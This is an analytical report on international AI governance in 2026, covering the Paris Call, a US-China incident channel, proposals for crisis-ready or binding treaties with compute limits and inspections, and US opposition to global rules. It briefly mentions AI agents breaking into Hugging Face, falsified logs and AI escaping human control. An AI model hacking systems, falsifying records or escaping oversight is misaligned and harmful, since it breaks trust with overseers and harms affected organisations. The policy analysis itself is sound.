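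The Paris Call has an odd membership for a small-group agreement. Several of its governments have no frontier laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed it without the United States, the government best placed to hold them to their commitments. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to make AI a main focus when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. That would at least bring the discussion to a group of major economies that includes both the United States and China.

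### Starting with the developers

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, begins with the companies. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI developers, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). In their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees also looked to the developers.

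This approach can start quickly because a company can admit evaluators without a treaty or a summit. The evaluators could also make a channel between governments more useful. They would be present during internal testing, and if they had the right to report directly to a regulator, officials would not have to wait for the company to decide that an incident was serious.

Coordinating the pace is much harder. A company that slows down may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, so each will want proof that the others have slowed down too. An agreement among competitors to delay their products could also break competition law unless governments permitted it. And the leading American companies have little reason to hold back for long if they believe Chinese developers will use the time to overtake them. The developers can therefore begin without governments, but will probably need them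 by the second step.

### Legitimacy, exclusion and rivalry

Critics object that a small group has no right to make decisions that affect everyone. Naím expected this objection and replied that a deal among a few countries could become the foundation for a more inclusive one. Climate diplomacy offers some support. The United States and China announced their emissions plans together in November 2014, and almost every country adopted the Paris Agreement a year later. But the other governments took part in negotiating that agreement. If Washington and Beijing settled the rules for AI first and then invited others to accept them, the objection would still apply.

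A group can reduce the problem by staying open to new members. The Dutch list of Paris Call signatories includes Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, and others can still join. A confidential channel is harder to open to others, since the United States and China would share less if dozens of governments could read their messages. The two countries could keep the channel private but promise to warn any country in danger. Their September announcements did not include such a promise, and a country in Australia's position would have good reason to ask for one.

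Another objection is that rivals will use talks to gain an advantage. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the September talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI. They also predicted that Washington would tighten its controls on China anyway, and it did. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing protested.

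The day before that, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, had signed the San Francisco Declaration. They promised to protect AI supply chains against theft and transfer to "hostile actors", according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*, from the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, described the declaration as made with China in mind. In some respects it is closer to Nordhaus's club than the Paris Call is, because the partners want to keep valuable technology away from certain outsiders. It is also a small group formed partly against China, one of the two countries whose cooperation an AI safety agreement needs.

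Defenders of the dialogue can reply that it doesn't require trust or shared technology. The experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the two countries to cooperate on technology, but a warning about an escaped agent helps the recipient without weakening the sender if it leaves out the model's secrets. Trump and Xi also went ahead with their meeting despite the new chip rules. This is some evidence that talks on AI risk can survive a trade dispute, although neither leader has yet had to admit to the other that a dangerous system has escaped.

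A small group may also lose control of the technology. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, including by removing the safeguards. The Paris signatories acknowledged this risk but also wanted to preserve the benefits of open publication. An agreement among today's leading developers could control how they test and release their next models, but it could not recall models that people have already downloaded. Supporters can still argue that the most dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in a few laboratories, so even a short period of control would give other countries time to prepare.

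## The case for preparing now and agreeing after a crisis

Neither the US-China channel nor the Paris Call binds anyone, and some analysts doubt that governments can do much better in normal times. These analysts expect a binding agreement on AI only after an accident or attack serious enough to frighten the main powers. Until then, they want governments to draft the texts, train response teams and get to know their counterparts.

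Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for this view in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published the paper in March 2026, less than four months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The response to that attack is therefore an early test of the argument.

### Why agreement stalls in normal times

According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the countries that matter most have little to gain from a binding agreement. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to limit them through a treaty. China cannot accept checks that would show outsiders its companies' training methods and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it. Middle-sized powers are wary of strict rules because they worry about losing access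 to the best models. Most governments also lack the staff and computers to check whether companies are complying. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which is less than the major laboratories spend in a week by the paper's estimate.

A crisis can change these calculations because doing nothing then has worse consequences. Leaders have less time to decide, and governments are less able to veto action because they can expect blame for the next disaster if they block it. This opportunity ends when attention moves on or the old interests recover. Governments have no time to design new rules while it lasts, so they use whatever institutions and drafts already exist. The paper's examples include nuclear safety after Chernobyl and bank regulation after 2008.

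Wilkinson and colleagues claim that crises often lead to rules of some kind, but not that they reliably lead to good ones. They call their approach "second-best" and accept that governments can cooperate in narrow areas without a crisis. The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September is therefore consistent with their argument, but a binding treaty on frontier AI would contradict it if governments reached one without a crisis.

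### Focusing events

The argument relies on the political science concept of a "focusing event", a term John Kingdon introduced in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term to events that are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal that harm is possible, concentrate that harm on a particular area or group, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. In *After Disaster*, he compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill is a standard example because it ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

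Attention to a crisis is only the first step towards agreement. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field, and that interest groups then often try to widen the issue or contain it. For example, campaigners might present an AI accident as a danger of the whole technology, while the company responsible might call it a fault in one test.

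Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can predict how much influence an event will have. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, reviews the later research and reports that many disasters change nothing. A single event seldom opens a window for reform, which more often follows repeated experience of the same problem. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but rarely lead to new policy, because the subject is so divisive that each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Even a new law doesn't prove that a government has learned anything, since many laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing programmes.

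Much of this research also concerns politics within one country, so far fewer cases support the claim that focusing events lead to international agreements. A legislature can pass a law by majority once the public mood shifts, but governments need each other's consent to make a treaty, and a shock that shifts opinion in one country may not shift it in another.

### Four conditions for lasting rules

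Wilkinson and colleagues compare three of those cases: the 2007–08 financial crisis, a 2017 ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. They judge that the financial crisis led to lasting international rules because it met four conditions at once.

- Symmetric harm means that all the major powers suffer, so none of them can treat the crisis as a rival's misfortune.
- Existing institutions give governments a place to meet and staff who already know the subject.
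- Clear causation means that experts understand what went wrong and can explain it in terms that everyone shares.
- Concentrated authority lets a few officials decide quickly, and it works only if others accept their right to do so.

An AI failure that froze banks in New York, London and Shanghai on the same morning might meet the first three conditions, because central banks and finance ministries already work together and understand how panic spreads. An AI agent that broke into hospitals in a single country would probably not meet the first condition.

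These conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Only one of the three cases met all four, and the researchers drew the conditions largely from that case, so nobody can tell which mattered most. In a later list, they replace concentrated authority with a sector where people already trust technical experts. With "symmetric harm", shared losses may matter more than whether one country is to blame. The financial crisis began in the American mortgage market, so other governments had an obvious country to blame, but they cooperated anyway.

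### WannaCry

The ransomware case shows what can happen when a crisis meets some of these conditions at home but not abroad. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread around the world, encrypting files and demanding payment in bitcoin to unlock them. It exploited a software flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, and one estimate put the worldwide cost at around $8 billion. It cost Britain's National Health Service (NHS) £92 million and hit about a third of the trusts that run its hospitals and other services. Hospitals diverted ambulances and cancelled appointments, and some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough.

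Private companies and the National Cyber Security Centre, a government body then quite new, led the early response in Britain. They shared information informally, which worked well. By the evening, an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a web domain.

Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises and added cyber risks to the work of its central emergency unit. Arrangements between governments changed little. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any international institution with jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

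Other explanations also fit the facts. The researcher had ended the immediate danger within hours, which left governments with little to decide together. Investigators later traced the attack to a group linked to North Korea, so governments turned to assigning blame. Governments also had a text of sorts before the attack, because a UN expert group had developed norms for state behaviour in cyberspace as early as 2015. The outcry over British hospitals helped to clarify that health care should be off limits. States reaffirmed the norms in later UN talks but did not turn them into a treaty. A text prepared before a crisis may therefore achieve little if no institution has the power to apply it.

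### Off-the-shelf treaties

To avoid another WannaCry, Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" treaties that they can adopt once a crisis creates the will to do so. States would settle the core of each treaty in advance: its scope and purpose, the main obligations, the technical and political language, how governments would carry it out and, in general terms, how they would deal with violations.

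Other parts would be modular, so governments could choose the ones that suit the crisis. One version might cover finance and another biological weapons, with different participants and institutions for each. States could adjust the text later through an amendment procedure. Governments would leave the hardest questions, including enforcement, who pays, and how much sovereignty each state gives up, until they approved the treaty and brought it into force.

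The paper's example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Under the amendment, governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, a full draft led by the United States was ready years before it had enough political support, so governments could agree faster once they had the will. Informal talks alongside the official negotiations also let countries explore ideas without committing themselves.

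This is good evidence that a draft can save time, but weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because in this account no sudden disaster brought governments together. They also had a working treaty to amend, and AI has no equivalent.

Putting off the hardest questions could also leave a draft complete except for its most important parts, enforcement and sovereignty, on which the United States and China disagree in normal times. Leaders might settle those points more easily in a crisis, but they would be rushing, which the draft was supposed to prevent. Even after adoption, the treaty would not be binding until governments ratified it or agreed to apply it provisionally.

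Some preparations don't require a treaty. International organisations could write and adopt their own procedures for AI incidents without waiting for states to agree. Governments could agree on "red lines", or levels of risk they consider unacceptable, and set a response to each. For example, if someone used AI to help design a biological weapon, that could trigger reporting of the threat. Governments could also pass domestic emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions and that courts can review. AI safety institutes could have formal duties in a crisis and send joint teams of experts across borders. Officials could practise their responses in exercises. Each of these preparations would be useful even if no treaty followed, which is a strong reason to make them even if one doubts that crises lead to treaties.

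### How the plan could fail

Waiting for a crisis makes sense only if governments can still act after the first one. An engineered disease or an AI system that nobody could shut down might do so much damage that governments could not meet afterwards, or that meeting would no longer help. Smaller shocks may come first. WannaCry was a serious but survivable warning, and Birkland's definition of a focusing event includes events that only reveal a possible harm. If reform usually follows repeated experience, a series of modest incidents could be enough to prompt it. But nobody can choose the size of a crisis, and small incidents may not move the US and Chinese governments to act. AI is also improving so quickly that there may be little time between the last warning and the disaster.

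Governments could also fall into conflict over what caused a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing COVID-19 as a warning, and AI makes it worse. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not deliberate. Falsified logs like those at Hugging Face would make the truth harder to establish. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint investigations, which could help, but allies who investigate together may not convince a rival they accuse.

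Governments may also write poor rules when they write them in haste. Officials tend to prepare for a repeat of the last disaster, and countries absent from the negotiations may have to live with the result, as many poorer ones did after the financial crisis. A draft written calmly in advance reduces this risk. But it can go out of date, so governments would have to keep revising it without a crisis to hold their attention.

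The strategy could also become an excuse for delay, because leaders who believe that real agreement must wait for a disaster have less reason to try for one beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues say plainly that they would prefer governments to agree in advance, but a minister who wants to delay could still use their argument.

### What the incidents of summer 2026 produced

The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents that summer gave governments a reason to act. About ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents. The Finland-Norway call came the same week, and the Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit followed in November. These steps were fast by diplomatic standards, but none created a binding duty.

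Washington and Beijing were already planning their dialogue two months before the attack, so the incidents were not the only cause. They may have sped up that process and given it a practical subject, which would fit the claim that crises usually push governments to use arrangements they already have.

Vetoes showed little sign of weakening. Trump said in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the two leaders' meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but that they announced no major breakthrough. Kyle Chan had said before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

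Wilkinson and colleagues could reasonably answer that their conditions predict this result. The harm was limited and fell on a few victims, OpenAI needed several days to identify the cause, and no international body had the authority to take charge. But this answer makes the thesis hard to disprove, because supporters can attribute any weak response to a missing condition. A fairer test would be a crisis that met all four conditions.

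The incidents show how much preparation remained to be done. In mid-November, four months after the attack, the investor Stephen Wu was still asking who would staff each end of the US-China line. A stolen model, a break-in by an AI agent and a market crash would each need different people to answer. The two governments could decide who those people would be before another crisis. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

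## The case for a binding treaty before any crisis

Advocates of an early treaty think waiting for a crisis is too dangerous, because an AI system far more capable than people could permanently escape human control or cause human extinction. They also argue that rivals will not keep an agreement they cannot check, because each will suspect the other of continuing development in secret. So they want a binding treaty with inspections.

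In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned about artificial superintelligence, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. The case for such a demanding treaty depends heavily on this estimate, and a government that puts the risk far lower will not think its demands justified.

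Scher and colleagues argue against waiting. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, so they may create a dangerous one without realising it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another. Delay also gives states time to build secret data centres. The researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that an agreement between only those two countries might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up.

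Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, adds that governments see less to lose by compromising while the danger looks distant. That may be true, but a distant danger also gives them less reason to negotiate at all.

### What the two treaties would limit

The draft from Scher and colleagues has 15 articles. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposes a milder "conditional AI safety treaty" as a list of provisions. Both proposals start from the amount of computation that developers use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and it requires specialised chips that inspectors can count.

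Article IV of the draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission, and smaller ones do not. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could give one more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Article VIII also bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. The draft allows for exemptions for safer uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Any unauthorised training beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

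The conditional treaty requires a developer whose model crosses the threshold to submit to audits. It has no fixed ban, but the developer's government must make the developer pause if public AI safety institutes find the risk unacceptable. The institutes would set and revise the threshold. A government could sign this treaty while still hoping that developers will manage the risks. The stricter draft makes sense only to a government that has given up that hope for now.

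The two treaties would also have affected the Hugging Face attack differently. The stricter draft mainly restricts training, so it would have prevented the attack only if it had taken effect before OpenAI trained the models involved. Audits under the conditional treaty would take place during development, so they might have found the agents' hacking ability before the test got out of control.

### Who would join and decide

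Both proposals need the United States and China. In the draft, these two countries hold the only initial seats on an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Other states may join the treaty, but the Council decides whether to give them seats and can amend the treaty without their approval. This would make decisions faster, but it would also create the legitimacy problem that small groups face. Treaty members could buy AI chips freely from each other, while there would be a presumption against sales to outsiders, which gives smaller countries a strong reason to join.

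The draft also contains a small emergency mechanism that lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the computation limits at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Council approves it for longer. As in the oil-sharing agreement, governments would grant this power in advance.

Scholefield and colleagues leave more to national bodies. AI safety institutes in different countries would form a network, and the treaty would cover both civilian and military models. They favour attracting other governments with trade advantages and a share of the technology's benefits.

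### Inspections and penalties

The stricter draft relies on keeping track of chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find these groups, move them where necessary and register them. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing before it began. They could also limit the speed of connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

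Governments would use their intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites and would offer asylum to whistleblowers who reveal them. They could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call.

Under the conditional treaty, public institutes would examine the inner workings of models, and accredited private auditors would check the developers' security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power they use. Governments would track shipments of hardware and look for data centres by their energy use. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

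The proposals differ most on what happens after a breach. Under the draft, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, and call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII lets any member sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities, even in a country that never joined, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A treaty cannot remove the rights of a state outside it, so that state could treat the attack as an act of war. Scholefield and colleagues make governments responsible for enforcing a pause but name no penalty for one that refuses.

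The Council's consensus rule weakens the stricter draft where it matters most, because either the United States or China could veto a challenge inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. The draft partly accounts for this, since each country would run its own verification and could act under Article XII without the Council's prior approval. But a dispute between them could then escalate from an accusation to sabotage or an air strike without a neutral ruling.

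### When cheating pays

A simple inequality shows why checking matters so much. A government that weighs only costs and benefits will comply if

gain from cheating < chance of detection × cost of getting caught.

Suppose that secretly training a banned model is worth 10 to a government, and that if caught it would lose 40 through sanctions, reduced trade and a damaged reputation. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 8, so the government gains by cheating. At 30 per cent, the expected loss is 12, which outweighs the benefit. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must exceed 25 per cent (10 divided by 40).

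Weak verification can also end a treaty that both sides would prefer to keep. If each government can see that the other would gain from cheating, it may cheat first to avoid falling behind.

Several weak detection methods can be adequate together. Three independent methods that each have a 10 per cent chance of detecting a secret project have a combined chance of about 27 per cent, just above the break-even point. This is a good reason to combine inspections with intelligence and whistleblowers, as the draft does. In practice, the methods would not be fully independent, because a government that hides a data centre from satellites will probably hide it from inspectors too.

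Early detection also helps. The calculation so far assumes that the cheat keeps the gain of 10 even if caught. If inspectors stop the project before it produces anything, the cheat loses that gain too, and the break-even point falls to 20 per cent. The draft's requirement for approval before training begins is therefore more useful than an equally reliable check afterwards.

But better checks will not stop a government from cheating if the gain is larger than the penalty. If it values the banned model at 50 and would lose only 40, it will cheat even when detection is certain. This is a serious problem for any AI treaty, because a leader may expect superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance, and nobody can easily punish a nuclear-armed superpower. Scher and colleagues answer that there is no gain, because the winner of the race would die with everyone else. Their treaty would be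 fairly stable between governments that believed this, but verification alone could not sustain it if one of them did not.

### How such a treaty would end

The obligation to stop also needs a way to end, which early proposals paid little attention to. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none with a test for when the treaty had achieved its purpose and should end. Most of their exit clauses deal with a state that wants to leave early.

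Several arms treaties let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences. North Korea used one in 2003 to leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and many other members still do not recognise its departure. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, instead let a member end the treaty for everyone after a minimum term, without giving a reason but with two years' notice. Japan ended it this way in the 1930s.

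For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that limits the computation used in training. Meanwhile, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Those conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke borrowed the idea of settling the details later from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Unlike that convention, which at first had no binding limits on emissions, this agreement would restrict AI from the beginning.

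Finke would also let a state leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke reasons that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up, but the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider overtook them. Most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required longer notice. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

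Scher and colleagues want a treaty of unlimited duration, with restrictions lifted only after conditions such as a years-long record of success in making AI systems safe. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, and others could still attack its AI projects afterwards. These withdrawal terms protect the remaining members better than Finke's clause does, but a government that wanted to leave in order to race ahead would have a strong incentive to keep its chips.

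Finke's version has the opposite weakness, because its limits eventually lapse if governments cannot agree. The oil agency's measures, by contrast, go ahead when its Board is deadlocked. As Finke acknowledges, developers who expected a fixed-term agreement to end could spend its last months preparing to expand.

### Thresholds and falling costs

Researchers disagree about where to set the limit on computation. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Computation is also an imperfect guide to danger, because better data or training methods can make a small model more capable than a larger one. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure capabilities before training, so they suggest a cautious limit on computation that officials can revise. Scholefield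 and colleagues would use the threshold only to select models for closer examination.

The UK AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The conditional treaty relies on institutes to judge whether a risk is acceptable, so two honest institutes could disagree about the same model, and a government could accuse a rival's institute of bias. Scholefield and colleagues propose that institutes could also require "safety cases", in which developers must show with evidence that the risks are below set levels. This would shift more of the burden of proof to developers, but institutes would still need to use judgement.

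Any fixed limit on computation weakens each year because models need less of it to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over four years developers could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today with only 10²² FLOP, the most that the draft allows without permission. Sixteen H100s could do that in about a week, compared with two years for the larger run. Small groups of chips are also the hardest to find. The researchers think that intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

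This is their main reason for restricting research, though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and watch where they work. But they admit that a small team with ordinary computers might escape notice. Bayer warns that strict controls could also push development underground, as Prohibition did with drinking in the United States.

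Delay could also make a treaty harder to verify. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing systems were not obviously capable of advancing the creation of superintelligence much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. At the four-month doubling rate, the length of task that AI can complete has grown more than tenfold since then. Under a treaty written now, inspectors might also have to monitor what models do, which the researchers expected to be harder and more intrusive.

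### Inspectors in the data centre

Even the original checks would be highly intrusive. Before a medium-sized training run, the developer would have to give the technical body supervised access to all its code and data. Wilkinson and colleagues pointed out that China has good reason to refuse checks that reveal its companies' methods. American companies would probably object too, and armed forces would not want foreign inspectors near their computers.

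Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors would not be allowed to remove data or storage devices, and that sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits. They also point out that governments already accept close supervision of nuclear facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. These are fair precedents for watching a building, but an AI inspector who reads training code might learn far more that would help a rival than a nuclear inspector does by counting fuel rods.

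The researchers hope chips will eventually report how people are using them without revealing anything else. Drawing on an earlier study, they estimated in 2025 that a robust enough version was two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips.

### The nuclear comparison

Advocates often cite nuclear treaties as proof that rivals can accept limits on a dangerous technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many point to important differences. Private companies lead AI development, while states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, and AI changes faster than nuclear technology did. Governments also lack a shared understanding of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

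The works disagree most sharply about verification. Some researchers doubt that inspectors could ever check AI as reliably as they check nuclear material. A 2023 study in the review argues that governments could make the problem no harder than ones they have handled before if they concentrate on chips and develop the methods in time. But chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, and a trained model, once published, can spread without its original hardware.

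Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence and shows which approaches are likely to fail. According to a study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see a freeze on AI the same way while American companies are ahead. Scher and colleagues, however, expect the United States to lose its lead under their treaty.

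The advocates also accept that precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures would work for AI. The nuclear record suggests how difficult it would be to make them work. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The treaty is still widely credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, but by the advocates' own reasoning an AI treaty would have to prevent every such failure. This is why their draft includes military force and why many governments would hesitate to sign it.

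### Building up to a treaty

Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. They describe a possible path that starts with less demanding steps, including a joint declaration by the two countries' leaders and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals or banks. They also recommend hotlines between American and Chinese officials, much like the channel the two governments announced in September 2026. That channel could be a first step towards a treaty, but Trump's rejection of global regulation two months later suggests the next steps are a long way off.

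Scholefield and colleagues want companies to report harm from AI now, because the public and politicians may act only after they see evidence of it. Their view is close to the case for agreeing on a treaty after a crisis, except that they hope a record of smaller incidents will be enough to prompt action.

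## The case against a new international mechanism

Trump opposes global regulation, which is an obstacle to any early treaty, and other officials and some company leaders share his view. They believe that governments should police AI at home, and companies should manage their own risks, before anyone builds a global institution. In its strongest form, their case is that nobody understands AI well enough to write lasting rules for it, and that a treaty would preserve today's mistakes because so many governments must agree to change it. A country that holds back could also lose its lead to a rival that only pretends to hold back. International bodies work slowly, and powerful companies or states may bend them to their own interests. Courts and regulators also already have laws against hacking, fraud and dangerous products.

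### What the US administration has said

*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) is the fullest official statement of this case. Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the February meeting in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that policies focused on speculative risks protect established companies from competitors and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also complained of an "atmosphere of fear" at the UN's Global Dialogue, whose first session was still five months away.

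Kratsios called regulatory frameworks necessary to earn the public's trust, and he wanted governments to update their existing rules for each sector and use. Health regulators would then oversee medical AI systems, for example, and financial regulators would oversee trading systems.

Trump went further in September. On the 14th he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that his government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*. Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said the United States would watch the technology through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

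Some of his allies doubt that even national legislation should come soon. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, the United States would lose the race to China. Supporters of "national action first" therefore have not settled whether it means new laws, stricter enforcement of existing ones, or mostly trusting the companies.

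### Talks with single governments

The administration has been much more willing to deal with other governments one at a time. Kratsios hoped AI would become an occasion for bilateral diplomacy, and in New Delhi the United States and India promised a global approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today. The United States also signed the summit's non-binding declaration. The United States and China were discussing their incident channel while Trump was attacking the "globalist scheme" in New York, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*.

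The administration seems to accept talks and texts it can abandon at will, and to object to new bodies that could tell it what to do. It still uses some older bodies, such as the International Energy Agency, whose oil release it joined in March. It would therefore probably object less to a mechanism for sharing warnings than to one that could limit American companies.

### What company leaders want

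AI company leaders disagree. The day after Trump's speech, Amodei and Altman went to the UN to ask for the oversight he had rejected, according to Roytburg's (2026) *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. A week earlier, Meta head Mark Zuckerberg had distanced his company from their call for a slowdown, saying that every AI company has to make sure its own technology is safe, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

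Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has questioned the motives of people who warn about the dangers of AI. In June 2025 he said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that developing it openly would be safer. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic should build AI. Huang has a financial interest, since limits on training would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

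### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. Google and Meta later did not join the Paris Call, although its commitments partly overlap with the Accord's.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the accord's text. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to make sure that the models do not hack other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator will check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

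The voluntary accord on AI standards between Trump and top AI leaders has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the text sets no penalties and gives no agency the job of supervising the companies. The text also leaves open who qualifies as an independent auditor and what the auditor must test, and it does not require anyone to publish the results. A company could choose and pay a lenient auditor, and the public might never find out. The signatories did accept that it might make sense to turn the measures into law "over time".

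Even the regular meetings carry a legal risk. Plaintiffs have already sued AI developers under antitrust law, alleging that the companies coordinated to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

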